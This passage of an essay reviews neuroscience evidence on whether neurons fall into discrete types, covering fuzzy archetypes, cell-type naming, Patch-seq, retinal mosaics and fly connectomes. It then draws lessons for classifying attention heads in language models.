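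They also quote a Basque proverb, "that which has a name exists", to explain why names matter. The proverb is an odd choice, because the danger of naming clusters is that people will believe a cluster is a real cell type just because it has a name.

### Cells that belong to several types

In *Beyond the frontiers of neuronal types*, Battaglia, Karagiannis and colleagues (2013) question a different assumption, that each cell must belong to one type. They reanalysed 200 neurons from the rat cortex using 43 features describing each cell's depth, electrical behaviour and molecular markers, but not its shape. Their algorithm, fuzzy c-means, is a version of k-means that gives each cell a share in every group. The groups are called **archetypes**, and a cell's shares add up to 1.

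If d_α is the cell's distance from the centre of archetype α, its membership in that archetype is

m_α = 1 / Σ_λ (d_α / d_λ)^(2/(μ−1)),

where the sum runs over all the archetypes and μ sets how much they may blur together. Take a cell at distance 1 from one centre and 2 from the only other. With μ = 2, its memberships are 0.80 and 0.20. With μ = 1.349, the value that Battaglia and colleagues chose, they are 0.98 and 0.02. A cell can therefore look mixed or nearly pure depending on the setting.

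The setting μ also determines how many archetypes appear. At high values, all the neurons formed one group. As Battaglia and colleagues lowered μ, the excitatory neurons separated first, then the fast-spiking interneurons, then the interneurons that make the molecule VIP, and then two more inhibitory archetypes named after the markers somatostatin and NPY. Further groups appeared only within very narrow ranges of μ, which is a decent reason not to divide the cells further. Cells that fitted no archetype went into a leftover group called "Unidentified Firing Objects".

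These are the memberships of three of the neurons:

| Archetype | Cell a | Cell c | Cell i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-spiking | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Somatostatin | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| VIP | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| NPY | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Excitatory | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Unidentified | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| **Typicality** | **0.96** | **0.08** | **0.14** |

Typicality is the largest membership minus the second largest. Cell a is a clear fast-spiking neuron, while cell c fires quickly with narrow spikes but also has traits of the somatostatin group. Cell i is closest to the somatostatin archetype because of its electrical behaviour, but it makes VIP and no somatostatin. A scheme based only on markers would have put it in the VIP group without indicating any doubt.

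Battaglia and colleagues classed 40 percent of the neurons as archetypal and 42 percent as atypical. These figures are less informative than they look because the cutoffs depend on the average typicality and its spread. If typicality had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same rule would have put 37.5 percent of cells in each class. The locations of the mixed cells are more informative. The method allowed for cells on the border between any two groups, but while eight neurons lay between the somatostatin and NPY archetypes, none lay between the fast-spiking and VIP archetypes, or between the excitatory neurons and any named inhibitory group.

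The archetypes also differ in how many features it takes to identify their neurons. Three were enough for about half of the excitatory and fast-spiking neurons, while the NPY group required at least 13. Battaglia and colleagues point out that researchers had described the types in a similar order, starting with the easiest to identify. However, the archetypes are not fully independent of earlier work, because the algorithm started partly from the centres of clusters that some of the same researchers had found in these neurons in 2009.

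Both proposals describe cells with fractions, but a membership of 0.70 differs from a probability of 0.70. If the probability expresses doubt about a cell's type, better measurements could remove that doubt, whereas a cell that really combines the traits of two archetypes would still be mixed.

### Names that researchers can revise

Researchers also need to refer to clusters before they know which ones will last. In *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain*, Miller, Gouwens and colleagues (2020) define a taxonomy as the output of a particular algorithm on a particular dataset. They call its clusters "provisional cell types" and give each one a permanent identifier. CS201910120_1, for example, is group 1 in a taxonomy dated 12 October 2019. If a later study splits the cluster, the old identifier still refers to the original group of cells.

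The system stores readable names separately as aliases, and one cluster can have several. An alias can be a historical name such as "chandelier", the name used in a publication, or a standard name that links matching clusters in different studies. The standard names are short labels such as "Pvalb 3", which includes a gene's name, and "L2/3 IT 4", which gives an excitatory type's layer and the kind of target its axon reaches. Miller and colleagues modelled the system on how geneticists track genes as they revise the genome sequence.

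*Neuron Names* (2019) takes the opposite approach and puts the evidence into the name, as in "neocortex M1 L1/6 interneuron chandelier PV cell". A reader can see the region, layers, shape and marker at once, but the name may have to change when those details are revised. Yuste and colleagues note that the best marker gene for a type is not always detectable in every cell of a cluster, and that it may not mark the same type in another species. Miller and colleagues add that long names made up separately for each study are hard to compare.

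Identifiers avoid these problems because they describe nothing, but researchers still have to decide which clusters in two studies are the same type. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this is often difficult and sometimes impossible. They also shorten "provisional cell type" to "cell type" for convenience, and a reader who sees "Pvalb 3" in another paper may not realise that it began as a cluster that one algorithm produced from one dataset.

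## Do neurons in the brain fall into discrete types, and what carries over?

Whether neurons fall into discrete types depends on the part of the nervous system. In the retina and the fly brain, there is good evidence that many do. In the mouse cortex, the subject of most of the naming disputes, neurons fall into a few clearly separate families, but the types within a family usually blend into one another. Much of this evidence comes from experiments that were impossible when those disputes began, such as measuring a cell's genes, shape and firing together, or comparing the complete wiring of two brains.

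### Genes, shape and firing in the same neurons

Researchers used to measure shape, electrical behaviour and gene expression mostly in different cells, so they could not tell how well the resulting groups matched. Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, measured all three in the same neurons with a method called **Patch-seq**:

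1. Attach a fine glass pipette to a neuron in a slice of living brain, inject currents and record how the neuron fires.
2. Let a stain spread from the pipette into the neuron's branches, so that someone can trace its shape later.
3. Suck the cell's contents into the pipette and count the RNA from each gene.

Scala and colleagues recorded from more than 2,000 neurons, and 1,329 passed the first quality checks. Only 646 had enough stain to reconstruct their shape. The researchers then compared each neuron's gene expression with an existing atlas of the same brain area and assigned it to the most similar type. They could place 1,227 neurons, covering 77 of the atlas's 90 types. Shape and firing were not used to define these types, so both provide an independent test of the types.

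The broad families passed this test. These are the large branches of the gene-expression tree, such as the interneurons that make parvalbumin, somatostatin or VIP. A classifier that used the ten neurons most similar to a given cell in shape and firing usually put the cell in the right family. The main exception was a pair of excitatory families whose axons go to different places but whose electrical behaviour overlaps strongly.

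Within a family, there were few clear borders between types. For example, the speed at which a VIP neuron's voltage responds to a current changed gradually from one gene-based type to the next. Scala and colleagues also compared 200 pairs of types from the same family. Pairs that differed more in gene expression also tended to differ more in electrical behaviour, with a correlation of 0.60.

That correlation shows gene expression carries information about firing even at this fine scale. It is weaker evidence for a continuum, because discrete types could produce it too. For example, closely related animal species tend to have similar genes and similar bodies but are still discrete.

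The variation inside single types is more convincing. In one VIP type, cells differed widely in their rebound, the overshoot in voltage after an inhibiting current stops. The cells with a low rebound also had gene expression closest to that of a neighbouring type, where a low rebound is normal. One would expect this pattern if the border between the two types cut across a gradient. Measurement noise can blur a border but is unlikely to produce differences that line up with gene expression. Scala and colleagues still could not rule out that technical problems, or a cell's exact location, explained some of the variation.

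Their results also help explain the experiment in which 42 experts named drawings of interneurons. The experts agreed most about chandelier cells, which turned out to be isolated in gene expression and uniform in their firing. They agreed much less about basket cells. In layer 5 of the cortex, Scala and colleagues found that small shrub-like, wide and tall basket cells lay in different corners of the gene-expression map, with intermediate shapes between them. The disagreement over basket cells therefore probably reflects gradual variation among the cells as well as loose definitions.

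Scala and colleagues think the tree of cortical cell types looks less like an olive tree, whose leaves are small and numerous, than like a banana tree, which has only a handful of big ones. If they are right, it may be impossible to list every cortical cell type the way the periodic table lists the elements.

### A map of 32,571 neurons by shape

Weis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the excitatory neurons of the mouse visual cortex, which earlier studies had divided by shape into between 9 and 19 types. They used electron-microscope images of almost a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain and reduced each neuron's dendrites to a branching skeleton.

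To avoid choosing measurements by hand, Weis and colleagues trained a neural network to describe each skeleton with 32 numbers. The network received two altered copies of the same neuron, for example with the skeleton rotated or some small branches missing, and learned to give both copies nearly the same description. By choosing the alterations, the researchers still decided which differences the network should ignore.

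They then tested whether the neurons formed clusters or a continuum:

1. Fit 20 clusters to the real neurons and record the centre and size of each.
2. Generate artificial data from 20 round clusters with the same centres and sizes. Repeat this with wider and wider clusters, until they merge.
3. Cluster each artificial dataset many times, with different numbers of groups and different random starts, and measure how well the runs agree.
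4. Do the same with the real neurons, and see which artificial dataset they most resemble.

For the real neurons, as for heavily overlapping artificial clusters, agreement between runs did not peak at any number of groups. At 20 groups, the agreement index was 0.63 for the real neurons and 0.62 for artificial clusters with a variance of 0.5. On the dip test, the best-separated real clusters fell between the artificial ones with variances of 0.3 and 0.5. The neurons still formed mostly a continuum when Weis and colleagues changed the network's training or used hand-made measurements from earlier studies.

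However, the artificial data that best matched the real neurons came from 20 separate clusters, so the test cannot rule out 20 real types with overlapping dendrite shapes. Weis and colleagues accept this and describe the choice between types and a continuum as a matter of degree.

Some groups were distinct from the rest, all of them in the deeper layers. About 17 percent of the neurons in layer 5 are thick-tufted cells, which have unusually long dendrites and send their axons out of the cortex. Another 4 percent have long, sparse dendrites at the base and send their axons only to nearby targets. The remaining 80 percent or so vary continuously. In layer 6, upside-down pyramidal cells and cells at the very bottom of the cortex were also fairly distinct.

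Whether cells look like a discrete type can depend on what is measured. The thick-tufted cells are clearly separated by shape, but they belong to one of the two excitatory families that Scala and colleagues could not tell apart by firing. Someone with only electrical recordings might well have concluded that these cells were part of a continuum.

### Pushing neurons into functional clusters

A third approach sorts neurons by what they respond to. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva et al., 2025) starts from a neural network that predicts how strongly each neuron in an animal's visual system will respond to an image. The network computes one set of image features for all the neurons and gives each neuron its own weights for combining them. Neurons with similar weights respond to similar things, so the weights are a behavioural embedding like those used for attention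 heads.

Earlier studies had looked for clusters in such weights and found none that were well separated. Nellen and colleagues asked whether the clusters would appear if training encouraged them. They minimised

prediction error + β × clustering penalty,

where β sets the strength of the encouragement. To calculate the penalty, the method gives each neuron a share in every cluster, then squares and rescales the shares to make them more decisive. With two clusters of equal size, shares of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.69 and 0.31. Training moves the neuron's weights so that its actual shares approach the sharper ones.

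If discrete types exist, this pressure should do little harm to the predictions, and separate training runs should find the same groups. Both happened with retinal neurons from marmoset monkeys, which biologists already accept fall into discrete types. In a sample with four known types, one with only five cells, three runs agreed almost perfectly (an index of 0.96), and their clusters closely matched the known types.

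Nellen and colleagues clustered neurons from the visual cortex of seven mice, trying every fifth number of clusters from 5 to 60. The clustering penalty roughly doubled the agreement between runs, but agreement did not peak at any particular number of clusters. Very high values of β produced neat islands on a t-SNE map, but they made the predictions worse and did not improve agreement between runs. The method had apparently created the islands by erasing real differences between neurons, which is a good reason not to trust a map of heads or features just because its clusters look clean.

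Nellen and colleagues conclude that the mouse visual cortex probably has no discrete functional types. This is plausible, but the missing peak is ambiguous because the peak also disappeared in the artificial data when 20 real clusters overlapped. The retina was also an easier test, since there were only four types to recover.

These three studies share an author, Andreas Tolias, so they are not fully independent. But Scala and colleagues report that a parallel study, which set out to define types of inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex, also often found continuous variation.

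### Why the retina is different

Retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, are probably the best case for discrete neuron types in mammals. The mouse, for example, has four types of alpha ganglion cell, all with large bodies, thick axons and wide dendrites. Three were already known. One responds for as long as a light is on, one for as long as it is off, and one only briefly when it goes off. Krieger, Qiao and colleagues found the fourth, which responds briefly when a light comes on (*Four alpha ganglion cell types in mouse retina*, 2017).

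Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022), in *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*, attempted to classify all the ganglion cells. They recorded how each cell responded to spots of light of 12 sizes, and tested some cells with moving bars and gratings. The size of the spot can matter a great deal. One type responds when a small spot appears, but responds to a large spot only when it disappears. They then examined the shape or genes of some of the same cells:

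| Evidence | Cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response to light | 1,859 | 42 types |
| Shape | 136 | in 30 of 32 types, members were more alike than cells in general |
| Genes | 103 | many types matched a cluster from an earlier study of gene expression |

Goetz and colleagues assigned the 42 types by hand, so their expectations could have influenced the groups. The comparison of shapes is a fairly easy test, because even a crude grouping could make members more alike than random pairs of cells. The match with genes is stronger evidence, because the clusters came from an earlier study that sorted 35,699 other cells by gene expression alone. A classifier that used only the responses to spots chose the right type 59 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for guessing among the 34 types it could choose from. It never correctly identified nine of those types, although some types had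 few examples to learn from.

In the retina, researchers can also check a proposed cell type by looking at where its cells sit, independently of their responses, shapes or genes. In many of these types, the cells are evenly spaced in a pattern called a **mosaic**, so that together they sample the whole image. If a researcher merged two types by mistake, some cells in the combined group would sit almost on top of each other, whereas if one type were split in two, each half would have gaps in its coverage.

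A mosaic can be evidence for a type that other tests miss. Researchers who sorted ganglion cells by shape found one type that makes up 5.8 percent of the total and forms a clear mosaic. Goetz and colleagues could not find this type in thousands of recordings, and suspect that it does not respond to the spots of light they used. Similarly, clustering attention heads by their behavior on text without repetition could miss induction heads.

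The number of ganglion cell types has also stayed fairly constant. Separate studies of function, shape and genes have all arrived at roughly 45. If groups are well separated, a larger sample should not change their number much. *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina* (2024) pooled 77,900 ganglion cells, more than twice as many as the earlier gene study, and recovered all 45 known gene-based types. It split only two of them further, and one of those splits separated cells that prefer opposite directions of motion. In the cortex, by contrast, the number of inhibitory types more than doubled from one atlas to the next.

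In the retina, different measurements agree on which cells belong together but agree much less on which types are related. Goetz and colleagues tested whether types that are neighbours in function are also neighbours in shape or gene expression, and found only modest similarity. The pattern is nearly the reverse within a cortical family, where measurements agree on which types are similar but not on where one type ends and the next begins. This comparison is rough, because Goetz and colleagues measured closeness on two-dimensional maps, which distort distances.

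### Checking fly types in a second brain

Fly researchers can test their neuron types by looking for them in another fly. They use **connectomes**, maps of the neurons in part of a nervous system and the connections between them. The first large connectome of the adult fly, the hemibrain, covered about half of one female's brain. Researchers sorted its neurons into 5,235 types by shape, 90 percent of them new.

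In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested whether each type also appeared in a second female fly, whose whole brain had since been mapped. They aligned the two brains, used software to find neurons with similar shapes, and reviewed the possible matches by eye and by comparing the neurons' connections.

| Result in the second brain | Types | Share |
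|---|---|---|
| Matched one to one | 2,920 | 56% |
| Matched after merging or splitting | 664 | 13% |
| Not reliably found | 1,651 | 32% |

The unmatched third is surprising, because Schlegel and colleagues estimate that 99 percent of the hemibrain's neurons have a close counterpart in the second brain. But the boundaries between hemibrain types often could not be found there. A neuron might resemble two hemibrain types equally well, while its neighbour resembled one of those and a different type. Some neurons were cut off at the edge of the hemibrain, but this explained only part of the problem. The hemibrain researchers had also preferred to split groups when in doubt, assuming that others could merge them later. Merging often wasn't enough, because the corresponding neurons grouped differently in the second brain.

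Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, in which a type is a group of neurons that are more similar to a group in another brain than to any other neurons in their own. In practice, they cluster the neurons of several brain hemispheres together and look for the smallest clusters that contain about the same number of neurons from each. This removes much of the freedom in deciding how finely to divide a tree of clusters. For example, the hemibrain type AOTU063 has six neurons in each hemisphere, all similar in shape. Clustering by connections splits them into two groups, each with the same number of neurons from each hemisphere, so Schlegel and colleagues count two types.

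Evidence from a third brain suggests that the classification is becoming more stable. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the entire central nervous system of a male fly and matched 97.5 percent of its neurons to a type from an earlier connectome. They revised the labels of about 4 percent of the neurons in Schlegel and colleagues' brain, whereas over 44 percent of the hemibrain's types had to be revised in the earlier comparison. This is a large improvement, even though the first figure counts neurons and the second counts types, and fitting neurons into existing types is easier than rediscovering the types from scratch.

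Most types also occur in both sexes. The final version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026), lists 8,069 types that are the same in males and females, 138 that differ in form, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females.

However, 59 percent of the fly neuron types in Schlegel and colleagues' sample had just one neuron per hemisphere. Finding such a type again means recognising an individual neuron in another animal, which is different from showing that many neurons within one brain form a group.

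### What carries over to attention heads

Evidence from the cortex suggests that broad labels for heads are likely to be safer than narrow ones. In GPT-2 small, for example, five heads have far higher induction scores than the rest on random tokens, but differences among induction heads, such as how many tokens must match, look more like differences of degree than subtypes. It would make sense to describe an induction head by its family and its position within that family, as Scala and colleagues describe a cortical neuron. But broad groups of heads are not always as distinct as cortical families. Scores for previous-token heads, for instance, decline gradually after the first.

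Researchers could also study attention heads the way Patch-seq studies neurons, by recording several properties of the same heads in the same model: where each head attends, what it writes, how it develops in training and what happens when it is removed. The study that grouped 16 heads by their development came close to this. With more heads, researchers could repeat Scala and colleagues' comparison and test whether heads that attend in similar ways also write similar things. If attention and output were strongly related within a named type, with no gaps between heads, that would suggest a continuum like the one in the cortex. If attention and output gave the same groups but different relationships between those groups, heads would be more like retinal ganglion cells.

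Any such comparison would have to account for layer. In one family of excitatory neurons, Scala and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between differences in gene expression and differences in depth within the cortex. Attention heads in the same layer also tend to be alike, so depth could create a similar relationship between their attention and their output.

The fly studies show how to use a second individual, and the equivalent for a network is a model trained from another seed. Applied to heads, Schlegel and colleagues' rule would look for the smallest clusters that contain equal numbers of heads from every training run. In the earlier example of 12 heads with scores from 1 to 12, if every run produced nearly the same scores, the rule would find 12 types, each with one head from each run, even though no single run has a gap in its scores. If the scores varied widely between runs,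 most small clusters would lack heads from some runs, and the rule would have to merge them. The rule therefore compares the differences between heads with the variation between runs, which is impossible when clustering a single model.

With only two training runs, many pairs of heads would match by chance. Schlegel and colleagues recommend using at least three hemispheres to define fly types, and using at least three training runs seems sensible for the same reason. Researchers would also have to relax the requirement that a type have equal numbers of heads in each run, because the number of heads that do a given job can vary.

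Heads are harder to match than fly neurons in one respect, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. A fly neuron has a fixed place in the brain, so software can match neurons by laying one brain over another. But in *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*, Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026) align fly connectomes using only the pattern of connections. They used two male nerve cords to assign types to about 13,000 neurons in a female one. Researchers might similarly match heads by which earlier heads each one reads from and which later heads read from it.

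The hemibrain also shows the risk of defining types from a single individual. Its researchers were experts with detailed data on every neuron in the region, yet they could not tell which differences would recur in another fly. Many names for attention heads come from GPT-2 small, often from one trained copy of it. We can't use the hemibrain's 32 percent failure rate to estimate how many of those names would fail elsewhere, because the hemibrain researchers split groups so readily.

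### Where the comparison breaks down

Artificial neural networks are much easier to measure than brains. Scala and colleagues had to remove a neuron's contents to read its genes, and could reconstruct the shapes of fewer than half of the neurons that passed their checks. Weis and colleagues inspected 183 layer 6 neurons that seemed to have short dendrites and found that 45 percent were incompletely traced. Schlegel and colleagues estimate that, on average, 65 percent of the variation in connection strength between the two sides of a fly's brain is within the range that technical errors alone could produce.

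A researcher can record every head in a model exactly, on as much text as they like, then remove or alter any head and run the same text again. They can also retrain the model dozens of times. If two groups of heads blend into each other, faulty recording is unlikely to be the cause, although the choice of text or measurement could be.

The biggest advantage of classifying cells is that biologists know some of the causes that make neurons of the same type alike. Most neurons in the fly's central brain descend from about 120 identified stem cells on each side. Each stem cell has its own pattern of gene activity and produces its neurons in a set order. The number of neurons descended from a given stem cell differs by an average of only 3 percent between the left and right sides of the brain.

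Genes can also explain why a type exists in one animal and not another. In the male fly's central brain, Berg and colleagues linked 89 percent of male-specific neurons to at least one of two genes that control sexual development, compared with 6.4 percent of neurons that are the same in both sexes. This is the kind of shared cause that Boyd's account of natural kinds requires. Biologists can also use shared causes to settle difficult cases. Schlegel and colleagues would not put two neurons in the same type if they came from different developmental lineages, even if their connections were similar.

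Heads have no genes or ancestry. The heads in a layer usually start with the same structure and different random weights, and their later differences come from training. Induction heads probably all arise because continuing repeated patterns improves the model's predictions. But training optimizes the predictions of the whole model, so any head, or several heads together, can perform this function. A head can also take on a second function if that improves the predictions, as the line width head apparently did with years and long words. Mixed heads are therefore less surprising than mixed cells would be in the retina, where a cell's development helps determine its type.

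Neurons also have boundaries that no researcher chose, since each has its own membrane and nucleus. But the designer of a network decides how many heads each layer has and how many dimensions each head can use. A single head in a model with eight heads per layer might do two jobs that separate heads do in a model with 16. A researcher who sorted whole heads would then find different types in the two models, even if the models made the same predictions.
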